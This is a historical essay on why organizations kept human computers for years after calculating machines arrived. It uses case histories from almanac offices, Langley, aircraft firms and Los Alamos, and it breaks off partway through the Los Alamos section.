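Rising demand can protect jobs from automation for years and then stop protecting them quite suddenly. For example, a laboratory might process 100 tests a month at 40 hours of human work each, which takes 25 people. A computer takes over the arithmetic and leaves eight hours of human work per test. If engineers then order 500 tests a month, the laboratory still needs 25 people. Next, automatic film readers and plotters cut the human work to one hour per test. Even if orders double to 1,000, the laboratory needs only six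 or seven people, and if no human work remained, it would need none, however many tests were ordered.

A growing staff of human computers is therefore weak evidence that machines couldn't do their work. A laboratory with desk calculators, or with a computer that did only the arithmetic, could need more people than before. The power engineers Tympas describes are an example.

### How to tell rational delay from friction

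A staff list can look the same whether an organization delayed adopting machines for rational reasons or because of friction. To tell which, a historian needs to know what work the remaining people were doing and what it would have cost to use machines instead.

| Why people are still calculating | Rational delay or friction? | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Their jobs are too small to program | Rational | Job sizes and programming bills that put their work below the break-even point |
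| Managers expect a much better machine soon | Rational for a few years | Purchase papers that mention coming models, and an order soon after one appears |
| Nobody has yet redesigned the work | Rational while redesign costs more than it would save, friction afterwards | Training, trial runs and new procedures in the years before the staff shrinks |
| The machine can't do some steps | Rational | Duty lists full of film reading, data preparation or plotting |
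| Engineers order more calculations | Rational | Rising output per person while the staff stays the same size or grows |
| Managers don't know about the machine, or staff resist it | Friction | Large, repetitive jobs that stay at desks for years, then move when a manager changes but costs don't |

Bottleneck tasks and the demand response lengthen the replacement lag, which lasts until the staff has gone, but they don't delay adoption itself. The laboratory may use its computer heavily from the first day and still need people.

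Co-invention is the hardest to classify. Training programmers and testing new procedures cost money, so a manager who postpones a redesign that would cost more than it saves is acting sensibly, but one who never asks what a redesign would save may keep the same people for just as long. Historians could distinguish these cases by reading planning papers or comparing similar laboratories. If one laboratory gave up its human computers in 1955 and another, with the same prices and mixture of work, kept them until 1970, set-up costs could not explain the difference.

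Managers' explanations are weaker evidence than job records. A manager who distrusted the machine could also have said that the jobs were too small to program, and only records of the jobs' sizes would show whether this was true.

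## Case histories: observatories, almanac offices and table makers

Almanac offices did the same large, repetitive calculations every year, so they should have been among the first to benefit from machines. The fullest record of how one of them changed is *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office* (Sadler, 2008), a memoir by Donald Sadler, who joined the British office in 1930 and ran it from 1936 to 1970. It covers the machines, the people who operated them and Sadler's opinions of the machines' value. He wrote largely from memory and admitted that he usually preferred to wait before buying anything new, so those opinions need more caution than his account of events.

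### Punched cards at the Nautical Almanac Office

In 1930 the office had five permanent posts, one of them vacant, and some temporary staff, mostly women. Leslie Comrie, its superintendent from 1930 to 1936, put the total at 12 in *From Pukekohe to the Nautical Almanac*, a 1948 interview. Junior staff worked on packets of 61 computing sheets that covered a year. They usually filled in one line on every sheet, then came back to ask what to do next.

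Comrie's best-known use of punched cards was to calculate the Moon's position, which is the sum of many periodic terms. The mathematician E. W. Brown had published a table of values for each term at half-day steps. A human computer looked up one value in every table and added them. An experienced person needed about six hours for a single date. At that rate, a year of half-daily positions would have taken 4,380 hours, though consecutive dates went faster.

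Comrie's staff punched each of Brown's tables onto its own pack of cards. An operator took the next card from every pack to form the group for one date, and the tabulator added the group and printed the total. A sorter then returned the cards to their packs for reuse. Columbia University Computing History dates this work to 1927 and 1928. History of Information's *Key Achievements of Leslie J. Comrie* reports that it continued into 1929 and gives a total of 500,000 cards, well above the 300,000 planned.

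Comrie thought it wasteful to punch a number that a machine would read only once. This supports the earlier estimate that punched cards saved money only when an organization used the same cards many times. Comrie also avoided most of the cost of the machines by having his staff take their cards to other establishments, such as the government's Stationery Office, and use idle machines there. Sadler called the resulting unit cost "incredibly small", but it depended on other establishments having spare machine time and on Comrie's skill at finding it.

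Even the largest punched-card jobs still required a lot of human work. In the 1930s the office rented a machine that could multiply numbers on cards, and used it to calculate the positions of the Sun and planets for 1940 to 1960. The calculations required between 250,000 and 500,000 sines and other trigonometric values. Outside workers, paid by the piece, found most of them by interpolating in their heads.

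In August 1936 Admiralty officials arrived without warning and suspended Comrie, who had been running private computing jobs through the office. The punched-card work shrank after he left but continued. During the Second World War Sadler's staff still had to finish adding up the Moon's terms as far as the year 2000. The standard card had changed from 45 columns to 80, so they copied the old cards on another department's machine on Sundays, then did the additions on the manufacturer's machines at Cirencester.

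The decline had causes besides the loss of Comrie. By 1935 the office had finished most of its basic calculations up to 1960. When the Royal Air Force ordered a set of navigation tables in 1937, Sadler considered punched cards but chose National accounting machines. A National could hold several running totals and add one to another, so it could build up a table from its differences. The office already had Nationals and owned no punched-card machines, and the printers had to typeset the tables with either method. Five extra staff, mostly school-leavers, did the work for about £5,000, within 1 per cent of Sadler's estimate.

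Sadler's choice to delay therefore looks rational. But Comrie had made punched cards cheap by borrowing machines, and Sadler may have found them expensive partly because he was worse at arranging such loans. After Comrie left, the methods that depended on his contacts faded, but those that used equipment in the building continued. The office went on using the Nationals, which he had introduced in 1933, into the 1950s.

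### Wallace Eckert and the US Naval Observatory

Wallace Eckert's laboratory at Columbia University, which opened early in 1934, is weak evidence about costs, because IBM donated the machines, but better evidence about demand. In 1937 IBM, Columbia and the American Astronomical Society opened the laboratory to astronomers from elsewhere. According to Brennan's *The IBM Watson Laboratory at Columbia University* (1971), a history that IBM published, those who learned to use the machines were very reluctant to go back to desk calculators.

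Early in 1940 Eckert took charge of the almanac office at the US Naval Observatory in Washington. It was one of the largest computing offices in the country, but it had only desk calculators and no machine that could print figures automatically. Comrie had published his punched-card methods eight years earlier, and Eckert's own laboratory had been running for six. Eckert ordered IBM machines and within months was using them to produce an almanac for airmen. According to Columbia University Computing History, only a couple of air almanacs had come out before then, and people had made those by hand.

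This looks like friction, since human computers kept doing the work for years and it moved to machines when a new manager arrived. But the armed forces also urgently needed an air almanac by then, and Eckert may have found it easier to get money for machines than his predecessors would have. The history doesn't show whether any of them had asked for it.

The observatory kept using Eckert's methods after he left in March 1945. Its card-driven printer printed the predicted positions of 783 minor planets for 1947, and da Cruz reproduces a page of them in *Card-Operated Table Printer Sample*. Sadler visited in 1949 and was so impressed by the printer and the observatory's newer calculating punch that he ordered similar machines for Britain. George Wilkins, of Sadler's staff, spent part of 1957 at the observatory and learned to program electronic computers.

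Both almanac offices needed an enthusiast to begin using punched cards. Eckert's departure did less harm than Comrie's because Eckert left behind machines, a printer and people who knew how to use them, while Comrie left a stock of cards that fitted other organizations' machines. So an organization seems to depend most on one champion before it has its own equipment and trained staff. Two offices are too few to establish this as a rule, and the war also gave the American office a steady supply of work.

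### The wait for an electronic computer

In *Faster Than Thought*, Bowden (1953) described an office where about a third of the staff were astronomers and the rest were human computers. Many of the computers were young women who could operate a desk calculator but might not be able to explain what they were calculating. In the same passage, which Communications of the ACM quotes, Bowden predicted that complete mechanization "cannot be long delayed".

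The office was almost certainly Sadler's. Bowden wrote that elderly Cornish clergymen had once done its astronomical calculations by hand, and the *Nautical Almanac* did employ people in Cornwall, including Edwin Dunkin's father. Sadler also recruited many of his junior staff straight from school.

In 1953 the office was just completing its first full set of punched-card machines, 25 years after Comrie's work on the Moon. The tabulator and other basic machines were in place by early 1951, the calculating punch was fully working late in 1952, and a card-controlled typewriter arrived in February 1953. Sadler later thought the office would have done better to wait. In his view, new equipment had to run efficiently for many years to justify the effort of changing methods, training staff and programming, and most machines became obsolete before then.

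History of Information's *The Nautical Almanac is Finally Calculated by an Electronic Computer* dates the change to 1959, but Sadler's account shows a longer transition. In 1951 he and his American colleagues planned a new set of lunar positions for 1952 to 1959, which IBM calculated on its Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator, a machine with both vacuum tubes and relays. IBM charged nothing, and Sadler's office only had to convert the results to another coordinate system and share the work of publication. He estimated that this arrangement saved the office about £50,000.

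The office still had no computer of its own when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, so its staff predicted the satellite's passes by hand, using graphs. Soon afterward Sadler applied for a DEUCE, a computer made by English Electric. Richard Woolley, the Astronomer Royal, received a letter asking for the supporting case but lost it. Sadler learned of the budget meeting only a day or two beforehand and didn't get an allocation. He thought this was the main reason the office got a cheaper machine, the ICT 1201, in August 1959.

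Wilkins and a colleague, A. E. Carter, had to write basic software that would have come with a DEUCE. The annual report for 1963–64 called the 1201 "probably the least efficient computer still used in any research establishment". The office paid for time on an IBM 7090 in London for some of the lunar work. In May 1966 the office got a more capable computer, the ICT 1909. Bowden's prediction came true after six years if getting the first computer counts as complete mechanization, or after 13 years if complete mechanization required an adequate computer.

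The price records suggested that a small office could hardly justify a whole computer before about 1960, and this office bought its first in 1959. Woolley's lost letter and the Treasury's preference for British manufacturers affected which machines it got more than when. Sadler thought even 1959 was too early, and wrote in the late 1970s that computers had justified their cost only in fairly recent years. But he never learned to program one, and his staff spent the early 1960s asking for a faster machine.

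The human computers left gradually. Sadler mentions some staff reductions between 1952 and 1955 as the office used machines more. When the 1201 arrived, the office converted some junior posts into operator posts. Many of the young women left when they married, so the office could reduce desk work without dismissing people. Some of them continued to read proofs for the office at home. Others changed jobs within the office. Carter, for example, had come from the Royal Observatory's staff of computers in the 1930s, ran the punched-card machines in the 1950s and retired in the 1970s as computer manager.

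### The Mathematical Tables Project

At the Mathematical Tables Project in New York, most of the jobs disappeared because the money ran out. The Works Progress Administration, a federal relief agency, started the project in 1938 under Arnold Lowan, and Gertrude Blanch led the planning. According to NIST, the project produced 37 volumes of tables.

Estimates of the project's size differ mainly because they refer to different years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Before computers, there were these humans*, a review of Grier's book on the occupation, reports more than 300 human computers in 1940. The figure of 450 is for the project's peak, which Communications of the ACM's *Be Careful What You Wish For* dates to the Second World War.

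According to the review, half of the computers in 1940 worked with pencil and paper. NIST describes even fewer machines, just a few second-hand adding machines that the planners used to calculate starting values and check results. The project may have acquired more as it grew.

The project's financing helps explain why it had so few machines. The relief agency paid the human computers, while the National Bureau of Standards paid for premises, equipment and a few mathematicians. The Bureau could therefore add a person at almost no cost to itself, but had to pay for any extra adding machine from its own budget. The relief agency wanted to create jobs, so neither sponsor had much reason to replace people with machines. The project's use of pencils is therefore not evidence that desk calculators were uneconomic at ordinary wages.

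The relief agency ended its support early in 1943. The project shrank and moved within New York, and Lowan looked for war work to keep it going. His staff calculated tables for ballistics and for LORAN, a radio navigation system, and worked out how to clear minefields by bombing them. They also did calculations for the atomic bomb project without knowing the purpose of the work. The Navy continued to pay for the group after the war. In 1948 about 25 people moved to Washington and became the Computation Laboratory of the National Bureau of Standards, which is now NIST.

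The staff had fallen by about 94 per cent, from 450 to 25, three years before anyone could buy a UNIVAC. Machines can explain very little of this decline, though they may have affected its final stage, because sponsors had less reason to pay for a large human staff if they expected electronic computers soon. Human computers were beginning to lose their advantage by then, according to NIST.

The war raised the number of human computers in Britain too. MacTutor's *Donald Harry Sadler's publications* describes how the Admiralty found in 1942 that its scientists were doing their own calculations, often slowly for lack of training, and were giving up some investigations. The Admiralty set up a computing service around Sadler's almanac office, which took on many temporary clerks. After the war, former members of the service made up most of the new Mathematics Division at the National Physical Laboratory.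 A count of the almanac office's staff from 1944 to 1950 would therefore show a fall caused by the end of wartime work, which a historian could easily mistake for the effect of machines.

### Why so many tables appeared in the 1950s

More mathematical tables were published in the 1950s than in any earlier decade, according to Communications of the ACM, which relies on a 1962 bibliography. This seems odd, because anyone with a computer had little need for printed tables when a short routine could calculate a sine or logarithm whenever a program needed one.

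Table makers got computers before most of their readers did. Computers made new tables easier to calculate, and engineers, students and scientists who still worked at desks went on using tables. Most large universities and research institutions had a computer by 1960. According to Communications of the ACM, publishers then brought out fewer and fewer new tables, and by about 1980 hardly any appeared. Schools kept four-figure tables until electronic calculators replaced them in the 1970s.

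Sales of two booklets from Sadler's office show the same difference between table makers and readers. *Interpolation and Allied Tables* (1956) was for people who used printed tables, and Sadler guessed that it sold about 250,000 copies. *Subtabulation* (1958), which explained how to fill in the intermediate entries when making a table, sold far fewer, and Sadler knew of no reprint. By 1958 makers could calculate every entry directly on a fast computer, while many readers still had to interpolate. The comparison is imperfect because table makers had always been a smaller market and the first booklet was very cheap.

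The size of the peak is uncertain because Communications of the ACM gives no yearly counts, and a bibliography from 1962 may cover recent tables more completely than old ones. Even an accurate count of tables would be a poor guide to the number of human computers, since publishers could issue more tables while employing fewer people to calculate them.

### The four dates

| Organization and machine | First working machine | Machine work cheaper | Routine use | End of the human staff |
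|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nautical Almanac Office, punched cards | 1927–28 | About 1928, on borrowed machines and for cards used many times | 1951–53, on its own machines | Staff remained to run the machines and do other steps |
| Nautical Almanac Office, electronic computers | About 1951, at IBM | About 1960 for a small office | 1959–66 | Gradual, with no single year |
| US Naval Observatory, punched cards | 1934, at Columbia | Probably by 1940 | 1940 | Unclear |
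| Mathematical Tables Project, electronic computers | 1946 (ENIAC) | 1946–53 for a staff of its size | Never | 1943–48, as funding fell |

The Nautical Almanac Office's replacement lag depends on when desk calculation effectively ended. If most of it stopped when the ICT 1909 arrived in 1966, the lag was about six years counting from 1960, or about 15 years counting from 1951, when a large computer elsewhere could already do the office's heaviest calculation. However, the office used that computer free of charge and could not have counted on such an offer for its other work. The Tables Project has no replacement lag because nearly all of its staff had left before its sponsors could have bought a computer to replace them.

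## Case histories: aeronautical laboratories and aircraft firms

Aeronautical laboratories and aircraft firms had more money than the almanac offices and employed many more human computers, whose work changed with every wind-tunnel test. At Langley, some women still had the job title "computer" twenty years after the first automatic machine arrived. The aircraft firms, many of them around Los Angeles, left fewer staff records than the laboratories but better evidence of how fast engineers adopted new machines.

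### Pay and numbers at Langley

Langley's engineers did their own calculations until 1935, when the first five women computers took over some of the work. Langley had 75 women computers in 1942. The war raised its total staff from 940 in 1941 to 3,220 in 1945, and by 1946 it had trained about 400 women as computers, according to McLennan and Gainer. Probably fewer than 400 worked there at any one time, since that figure counts everyone trained.

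Under their civil service grades, a junior computer ("subprofessional") earned $1,440 a year and a junior engineer ("professional") earned $2,600. A chief computer earned $3,200. According to the 1942 memorandum on the computing groups, the women did more in a morning than an engineer could finish in a day. At starting salaries, half a day of a computer's time cost 28 per cent as much as a full day of an engineer's. Langley had therefore cut the cost of its calculations by about 70 per cent before it owned an automatic machine. To save more money, a machine had to do the work for less than the women were paid, which was much harder than undercutting the engineers.

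Computers also had good reasons to stay. Rowena Becker had earned $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina before she joined Langley in 1942. Langley let women keep their jobs after they married and had children, which few employers did, and in 1943 two nurses bought a house nearby to run a 24-hour nursery. Langley could therefore rely less on women leaving when they married than the Nautical Almanac Office could. Some computers stayed for decades, including Margaret Hurt, who spent 30 years at one wind tunnel.

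### The Bell machine and the IBM 704

Langley acquired its first automatic computer in 1947. It calculated with relays, the electrical switches that telephone exchanges used, although McLennan and Gainer call it the "Bell Electronic Computer". *Number, Please*, a chapter of Paul Ceruzzi's *Reckoners* (1983), identifies it as one of two copies of Bell Telephone Laboratories' Model V, which had more than 9,000 relays and weighed ten tons. *A Survey of Large-Scale Digital Computers and Computer Projects*, which Smith wrote for the US Navy around 1950, lists the machine as electromechanical. Bell's *Telephone Switching and the Early Bell Laboratories Computers* (1963) describes all seven of the company's early computers as relay machines.

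The Model V's relays were slow. An addition or multiplication took two seconds in all, according to Smith, compared with about ten seconds for a multiplication on a Marchant desk calculator. Its two arithmetic units could work on separate problems, so at best it multiplied as fast as ten operators. Its great advantage was that it could run all night unattended. Relays failed two to five times a day, but the machine checked each step, and if one unit failed at night, the other carried on with its own problem. Running day and night, the machine might have matched 30 operators.

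The machine was still an expensive way to multiply. Ceruzzi gives its cost as $500,000. By Nordhaus's formula, that is $100,000 a year, or 2.8 cents per multiplication if one unit works 2,000 hours. If both units work 8,000 hours a year, the cost falls to 0.35 cents. A junior computer who earned $1,440 a year and did 360 multiplications an hour cost 0.2 cents per multiplication. The comparison is rough, because wages rose during the 1940s, operators also had to copy and check their results, and the $500,000 may cover both copies of the machine. But at best the machine cost about as much per multiplication as the women did, so its arrival doesn't mark the start of Langley's replacement lag.

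The Model V did create new work for the human computers. Sara Bullock headed a computing group that programmed it to solve equations for air flow near the speed of sound. Like the women who programmed ENIAC, the group's members had worked as human computers and already knew how to divide a calculation into steps. Franz Alt, who had worked with the other Model V at the Army's Aberdeen laboratory, estimated that a person needed two or three months to learn to code for the machine.

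Langley's parent agency, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), had an IBM 704 by 1957. A photograph on History of Information shows it, but the caption doesn't name the laboratory. The 704 multiplied in about 0.2 thousandths of a second, roughly 10,000 times as fast as the Bell Model V. Arithmetic that took one unit of the Model V an eight-hour night would have taken the 704 about three seconds. Ceruzzi says the Model V went out of service in 1958.

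### The memo of 5 May 1958

Floyd Thompson, Langley's associate director, dissolved the West Area Computers in the same year. It would be easy to conclude that the 704 had made them unnecessary, but Thompson's list of new posts points to a different explanation. He named ten women:

| New post | Number of women |
|---|---|
| Gas Dynamics Branch | 2 |
| Supersonic Tunnels Branch | 2 |
| 20-Inch Hypersonic Jet Section | 2 |
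| 11-Inch Hypersonic Tunnel Section | 1 |
| Internal aerodynamics | 1 |
| Ground Loads Branch | 1 |
| Analytical Computing Branch | 1 |

Dorothy Vaughan went to a computing branch, and the other nine women joined groups that tested models or studied loads on aircraft. The 704 had probably not taken over most of the women's work, since the research groups would then have had little reason to want them.

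The memo doesn't describe their duties, but the usual work of human computers at a wind tunnel suggests that the groups still needed people because a 704 could do the calculations but couldn't read the test data from film. During a test, air pressure on the model pushed liquid up or down in rows of glass tubes, and a camera photographed the levels. A computer read each level from the film, often with a magnifying glass, and wrote it on a worksheet. After the calculation, she plotted the results by hand so that engineers could plan the next test.

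Missile tests produced even more film. *The Computing Boom in the US Aeronautical Industry, 1945–1965* (Vahrenkamp, 2019) quotes two IBM engineers on a test range where cameras along a 100-mile course each took 100 pictures a second, or 6,000 a minute. A crew of women needed two weeks to work out what happened in a single flight. An IBM calculator later took over the arithmetic, but somebody still had to measure the missile's position in the pictures.

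The West Area unit existed because of segregation, which probably also explains much of why it ended. In the 1940s, Langley began recruiting African-American women with degrees and put them in a separate section. Miriam Mann, who joined in 1943, had a degree in chemistry, but Langley required its black computers to take a chemistry course at Hampton Institute first. Another woman accepted a post in the chemistry division, but Langley reassigned her to the West Computers because the division didn't employ African Americans.

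The section also lent people to other groups, which over time kept them. Katherine Johnson joined in 1953 and spent only a few weeks there before moving to the Flight Research Division. In 1958 she moved to the Space Task Force, where she calculated trajectories for the spaceflights of Alan Shepard and John Glenn. By 1958 the section had probably lost most of its purpose, so the memo, which records where ten people went, is poor evidence of when machines replaced them.

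Job grades influenced who could leave computing. Langley hired Christine Darden as a computer in 1967, after she had studied programming at college. She spent five years computing and programming without promotion, then moved to research on sonic booms and later became an engineer with a doctorate. Programming had become part of her job as a computer without giving her an engineer's prospects. Managers who could get programming done at a computer's grade had little reason to abolish the grade.

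This helps explain why some sources follow Langley's human computers into the 1970s and others into the 1980s. The Human Computer Project, which is recovering the women's names and uses the later date, also includes "math aides" and data analysts. Counting people with those titles gives a later end date than counting only people who calculated by hand.

### Northrop's home-made machine

Aircraft firms had a great deal of calculation to do after the war, when the armed forces ordered jet aircraft and guided missiles at the same time. The military version of the Douglas DC-6, which entered service in 1946, had taken an estimated 1.3 million hours of engineering work, equivalent to 650 people working for a year. Firms employed women as computers to assist the engineers, but Vahrenkamp doesn't say how many.

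Northrop, near Los Angeles, was among the first to order an electronic computer. In 1947 it contracted with the company of John Eckert and John Mauchly, the designers of ENIAC, for a machine called BINAC to guide its Snark missile. BINAC arrived in 1949 and never worked properly there. It weighed two tons, and Vahrenkamp thinks nobody seriously expected to put it in a missile. He thinks the Pentagon used the $100,000 order mainly to support a young computer company, so the machine's failure is weak evidence of how much Northrop wanted a computer.

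Northrop's engineers had more success with equipment they already knew. In 1948 they connected an IBM calculator to an IBM accounting machine, so that a stack of punched cards could control a long sequence of operations. They nicknamed it the "poor man's ENIAC". Among other things, they used it to calculate how much runway an aircraft needed at different weights, temperatures, humidities and air pressures. To change one of these values, an operator swapped two cards and ran the stack again, whereas a human computer would have had to fill in another column of the sheet.

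IBM announced its own version, the Card-Programmed Calculator, in November of the same year. In *Math Miracles for Missileers*, a Computer History Museum essay, Brock (2019) treats this as a case of users showing a manufacturer that a market existed. A wired board determined which operations the machine could do, and the cards specified which to do next, so it wasn't a stored-program computer.

The number IBM built is uncertain. Weik's *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (1955), compiled for the US Army, gives "over 200" built and about 200 in use, and Vahrenkamp uses the same figures. Brock gives about 700 by the mid-1950s, citing a 2019 history of IBM. The larger number may include a later model, the CPC II, but neither source breaks down its total by model. Weik's figure was published closer to the time and is the safer minimum. The table uses his survey for all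 four machines and compares each machine's rent with the pay of desk-calculator operators at $2 an hour.

| IBM machine | On the market | Basic rent per month | Operators with the same total pay | Built by 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 604 calculator | 1948 | $550 | 2 | over 2,500 |
| Card-Programmed Calculator | 1949 | $1,575 | 5 | over 200 |
| 701 computer | 1953 | $17,500 | about 50 | 19 |
| 650 computer | 1954 | $3,250 | 10 | 120, with 750 on order |

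McCallum's rent for the 650, $9,000, was much higher, presumably because it included more equipment.

The Card-Programmed Calculator read at least 100 cards a minute. If each card called for one operation, the machine did 6,000 operations an hour, the output of 17 desk operators, and its rent equaled the pay of five. Each operation cost about 0.16 cents in rent, compared with 0.56 cents for a multiplication at a desk. The expense of punching cards and running the machine reduced this modest saving. For an aircraft firm with enough long calculations, machine work therefore became cheaper in about 1949, and much cheaper with the 701 in 1953.

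### Weeks of work in two hours

Douglas Aircraft used the simpler IBM 604 to design a guidance system. Its engineers W. Hunter and R. Johnson had to calculate how each component responded to signals of different frequencies. They used 200 pieces of outside data and repeated the calculation around 100 times until the results settled. According to Vahrenkamp's summary of their 1953 paper, each of these calculations took two hours with the 604, and the frequency analysis would have taken several weeks without it.

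The two times may not describe the same amount of work, because the summary doesn't make clear whether the two hours covered all the repetitions. If the work was the same, and "several weeks" means three weeks of 40 hours, the job went 60 times as fast. The 604 multiplied about 700 times as fast as an operator with a Marchant. Handling cards and preparing data would account for much of the difference between the two speedups.

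By 1953 Douglas was putting five million cards a month through its Card-Programmed Calculators, enough to keep three to five of them busy every working hour. It received an IBM 701 that May. C. Baker recalled in 1983 that the 701 multiplied matrices (grids of numbers) in two seconds, compared with two to four minutes on the older calculators.

Baker also wrote that engineers could now model an aircraft in detail before building it, citing the DC-7 airliner as his example. The Computer History Museum's *Douglas Aircraft assembly line*, a photograph caption, credits the 701 with saving months on the DC-7's development. Vahrenkamp objects that Douglas delivered the first DC-7s before April 1954, less than a year after the computer arrived. He infers from wartime bomber production that obtaining parts alone took two years, so the design must have been largely finished before 1953. Bombers are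 a loose comparison, but even a much faster schedule would leave little time to program a new machine, design an airliner and build it. The 701 may have shortened late calculations or work on later versions, but it can't have done much for the original design.

A large computer also needed many people. IBM recommended 15 to 25 programmers for one 701 on a single shift. United Aircraft had 80 people for one 701 and six Card-Programmed Calculators: 35 programmers, 35 operators and ten IBM employees. An engineer earned about $375 a month, according to Baker's comparison of the 701's rent with salaries. At that salary, United Aircraft's own 70 people would have cost about $26,000 a month, nearly as much as the machines' $27,000 rent. Operators probably earned less, which would lower the total, but people were still a large part of the cost of calculation.

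### Analogue computers as a rival

Engineers could also use electronic analogue computers to work out how an aircraft would move. Differential equations, which relate a quantity to the rate at which it changes, describe this motion. To solve them, engineers connected amplifiers so that voltages changed in the same way as, for example, the aircraft's speed and angle. They could then turn a knob to alter part of the design and see the new motion plotted as a curve almost at once.

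Reeves Instruments began selling such a machine, the REAC, in 1948, and there were 60 in the United States by 1950. Boeing, Northrop and Goodyear Aircraft also built analogue computers for sale. A basic one cost about $8,000 in 1953, roughly half the monthly rent of a 701. According to Vahrenkamp, it solved a set of ordinary differential equations in a minute, while comparisons in 1954 and 1955 found that a fast digital computer needed an hour. Early analogue computers made errors of 1 to 5 per cent, but the measurements engineers fed into them were often no more accurate.

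These machines took over some of the work of human computers. The Wright engine company built one in 1946 to design the controls of a turboprop engine. The machine could find the best values for up to 25 design characteristics in a day. Douglas used one at the California Institute of Technology to study flutter, a dangerous vibration of the wings. Without such a machine, engineers had to build a prototype, shake it to find its natural vibrations, and then calculate for months.

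But analogue computers could not multiply matrices, print a table of runway lengths or keep accounts. Very large ones took months to set up, and their many plug connections became unreliable. So from the late 1950s, some laboratories connected them to digital computers that supervised their settings.

Langley spent $1.5 million on five large analogue computers in 1960, after its parent agency had acquired an IBM 704 digital computer. It used them for the Mercury programme, the first American crewed spaceflights, because engineers needed a simulation that ran as fast as the real flight. Digital computers reached comparable performance in this work only in the 1980s, and Langley closed its analogue installation in 1990 because people had stopped using it. Digital machines thus displaced analogue ones there 44 years after ENIAC, but at most ten years after they could do the same job.

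### Were the firms eager or cautious?

Historians disagree about what these purchases show. Ceruzzi's *Beyond the Limits* (1989) describes aircraft firms that urgently needed digital calculation, with Northrop as a leading example. Brock gives a similar account of Lockheed's missile division, which ordered three IBM 650s and installed one of the first ten made. IBM had intended the 650 mainly for business, so Bob Bemer and his colleagues wrote their own routines for scientific numbers within months. IBM brought other customers to see their work and then hired Bemer in 1955.

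Vahrenkamp thinks such accounts exaggerate the demand because they leave out analogue computers. He describes firms moving cautiously from the 604 to slow digital computers and only then to fast ones. In *Mainframe Computers vs. Engineering Computing* (2018), he makes the stronger claim that the West Coast firms had no particular need for large, fast computers and that manufacturers had to create the demand through marketing. He points out that 70 of the 80 types of digital computer in Weik's survey stored numbers on magnetic drums, which were cheap but slow.

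Sales support his claim about analogue computers. Firms bought dozens of them before anyone sold a large scientific digital computer, and Langley was still buying them in 1960. The count of drum machines is weaker evidence because it counts models, so a design built only once counts as much as the IBM 650, which had hundreds of orders. It also covers universities and offices as well as aircraft firms. Drum computers were themselves digital, so their popularity shows that buyers wanted cheaper digital machines, not that they preferred analogue ones.

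The dates of purchase count against the stronger claim. IBM introduced the 701 on 7 April 1953. Lockheed accepted one on 14 May, Douglas received one the same month, and United Aircraft had one by October. Aircraft firms received at least five of the 19 machines: two went to Lockheed and one each to Douglas, United Aircraft and Convair. If Vahrenkamp is right that Douglas eventually had five, the total was nine. According to Weik's survey, United Aircraft ran its machine on three shifts, six days a week, and Lockheed ran its two at night and at weekends. Firms that had bought the machines only because of marketing would probably not have used them so heavily.

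Vahrenkamp also found no documents in which the firms asked for a fast computer. But before 1953 they had little to ask for, since the UNIVAC I was aimed at business and government offices. He accepts that the Card-Programmed Calculator created a demand for larger machines, which is close to what Brock argues. The firms seem to have bought each kind of machine soon after it became available and used it for the problems it suited. Their long use of analogue computers was sensible for simulation, and doesn't show they were slow to adopt digital machines for other calculations.

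### When the desk work ended

We can't tell when human computers left from how quickly organizations bought machines. Neither Brock nor Vahrenkamp counts them, and people in aircraft firms still did some calculations by hand long after the 701. In *Early Engineering Computing and Personal Calculators Come to Vought*, Collins remembers working in the early 1970s at an aircraft company with three linked IBM 360 computers. Engineers handed in a stack of punched cards and waited a few hours to a few days for the results. If they had mispunched a card, they started again.

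For small calculations, most engineers preferred a slide rule or shared an electronic calculator with four keyboards. Collins once spent half a day on that calculator fitting a straight line to maintenance data, writing the intermediate results on ruled paper. When he bought a $200 pocket calculator with a built-in routine for this, he repeated the job in under ten minutes. The large computers had been cheap per operation for years, but, as the theory of set-up costs predicts, most engineers didn't use them for small jobs because they required too much preparation and waiting.

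At Vought the engineers did their own desk calculations, while a group of women spent all day copying the engineers' coding sheets onto punched cards. One company's practice, remembered years later, isn't enough to generalize about the industry, but it does show that desk calculation could survive after a firm no longer had a separate staff for it.

| Organization | First working machine | Machine work cheaper | Routine use | End of the human staff |
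|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langley | 1947, Bell relay computer | 1951–53, with electronic computers | Probably by 1957–58 | 1970s or 1980s, depending on job titles |
| Northrop and Douglas | 1948, Northrop's linked IBM machines | About 1949 for long calculations, clearly by 1953 | 1949–53 | Unknown |

Langley's replacement lag, counted from 1953, was at least 17 years and perhaps more than 30. This measures how long the job title lasted, though its duties grew to include programming. Machines may have taken over most of the heavy arithmetic within a few years of the 704's arrival, but only records of what each person did could establish when.

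## Case histories: weapons and atomic energy laboratories

Weapons laboratories had urgent work and could spend far more on it than an almanac office or an aircraft firm, so the price of machines should have delayed adoption less. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had punched-card machines running about six months after someone first suggested them. But people there kept calculating at desks for roughly another ten years.

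### Too few houses at Los Alamos

*Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) reports that the first human computers at Los Alamos were about a dozen volunteers in the spring of 1943, many of them married to scientists there. The laboratory had plenty of money but little housing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, encouraged scientists' wives to work because they needed no extra housing or security checks. The group, later called T-5, grew to 25 people, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps. They worked at desk calculators in four-hour shifts of five or six people, and most problems took from part of a day to a few days.

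In late 1943 T-5 fell behind on calculations for a bomb that would fire one piece of nuclear material into another. The awkward shapes the pieces formed made it hard to work out how neutrons would spread through them. The laboratory couldn't house enough extra people to catch up. In October Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, the physicists who had set up the group, took the problem to their division leader, Hans Bethe. The procurement officer, Dana Mitchell, who had come from Columbia University, suggested punched-card machines like those in Wallace Eckert's laboratory there. He thought they could cut a calculation from many months to a few weeks.

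The US Department of Energy's *Computers* dates the purchase to September 1943. That seems too early, because according to *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021), Frankel was still travelling in January 1944 to find out whether the machines suited the problem. IBM's machines arrived on 4 April 1944. By then the laboratory wanted them mainly for the implosion bomb, a different design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction.

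### The race

In March, before the machines arrived, Frankel, Nelson and the physicist Richard Feynman tested the procedure on T-5. One person only added, another only multiplied, and each passed the result to the next person on an index card. T-5 ran as an assembly line for this test, although Grier found no computing office that was organized that way. The group worked as fast as the physicists expected the machines to work.

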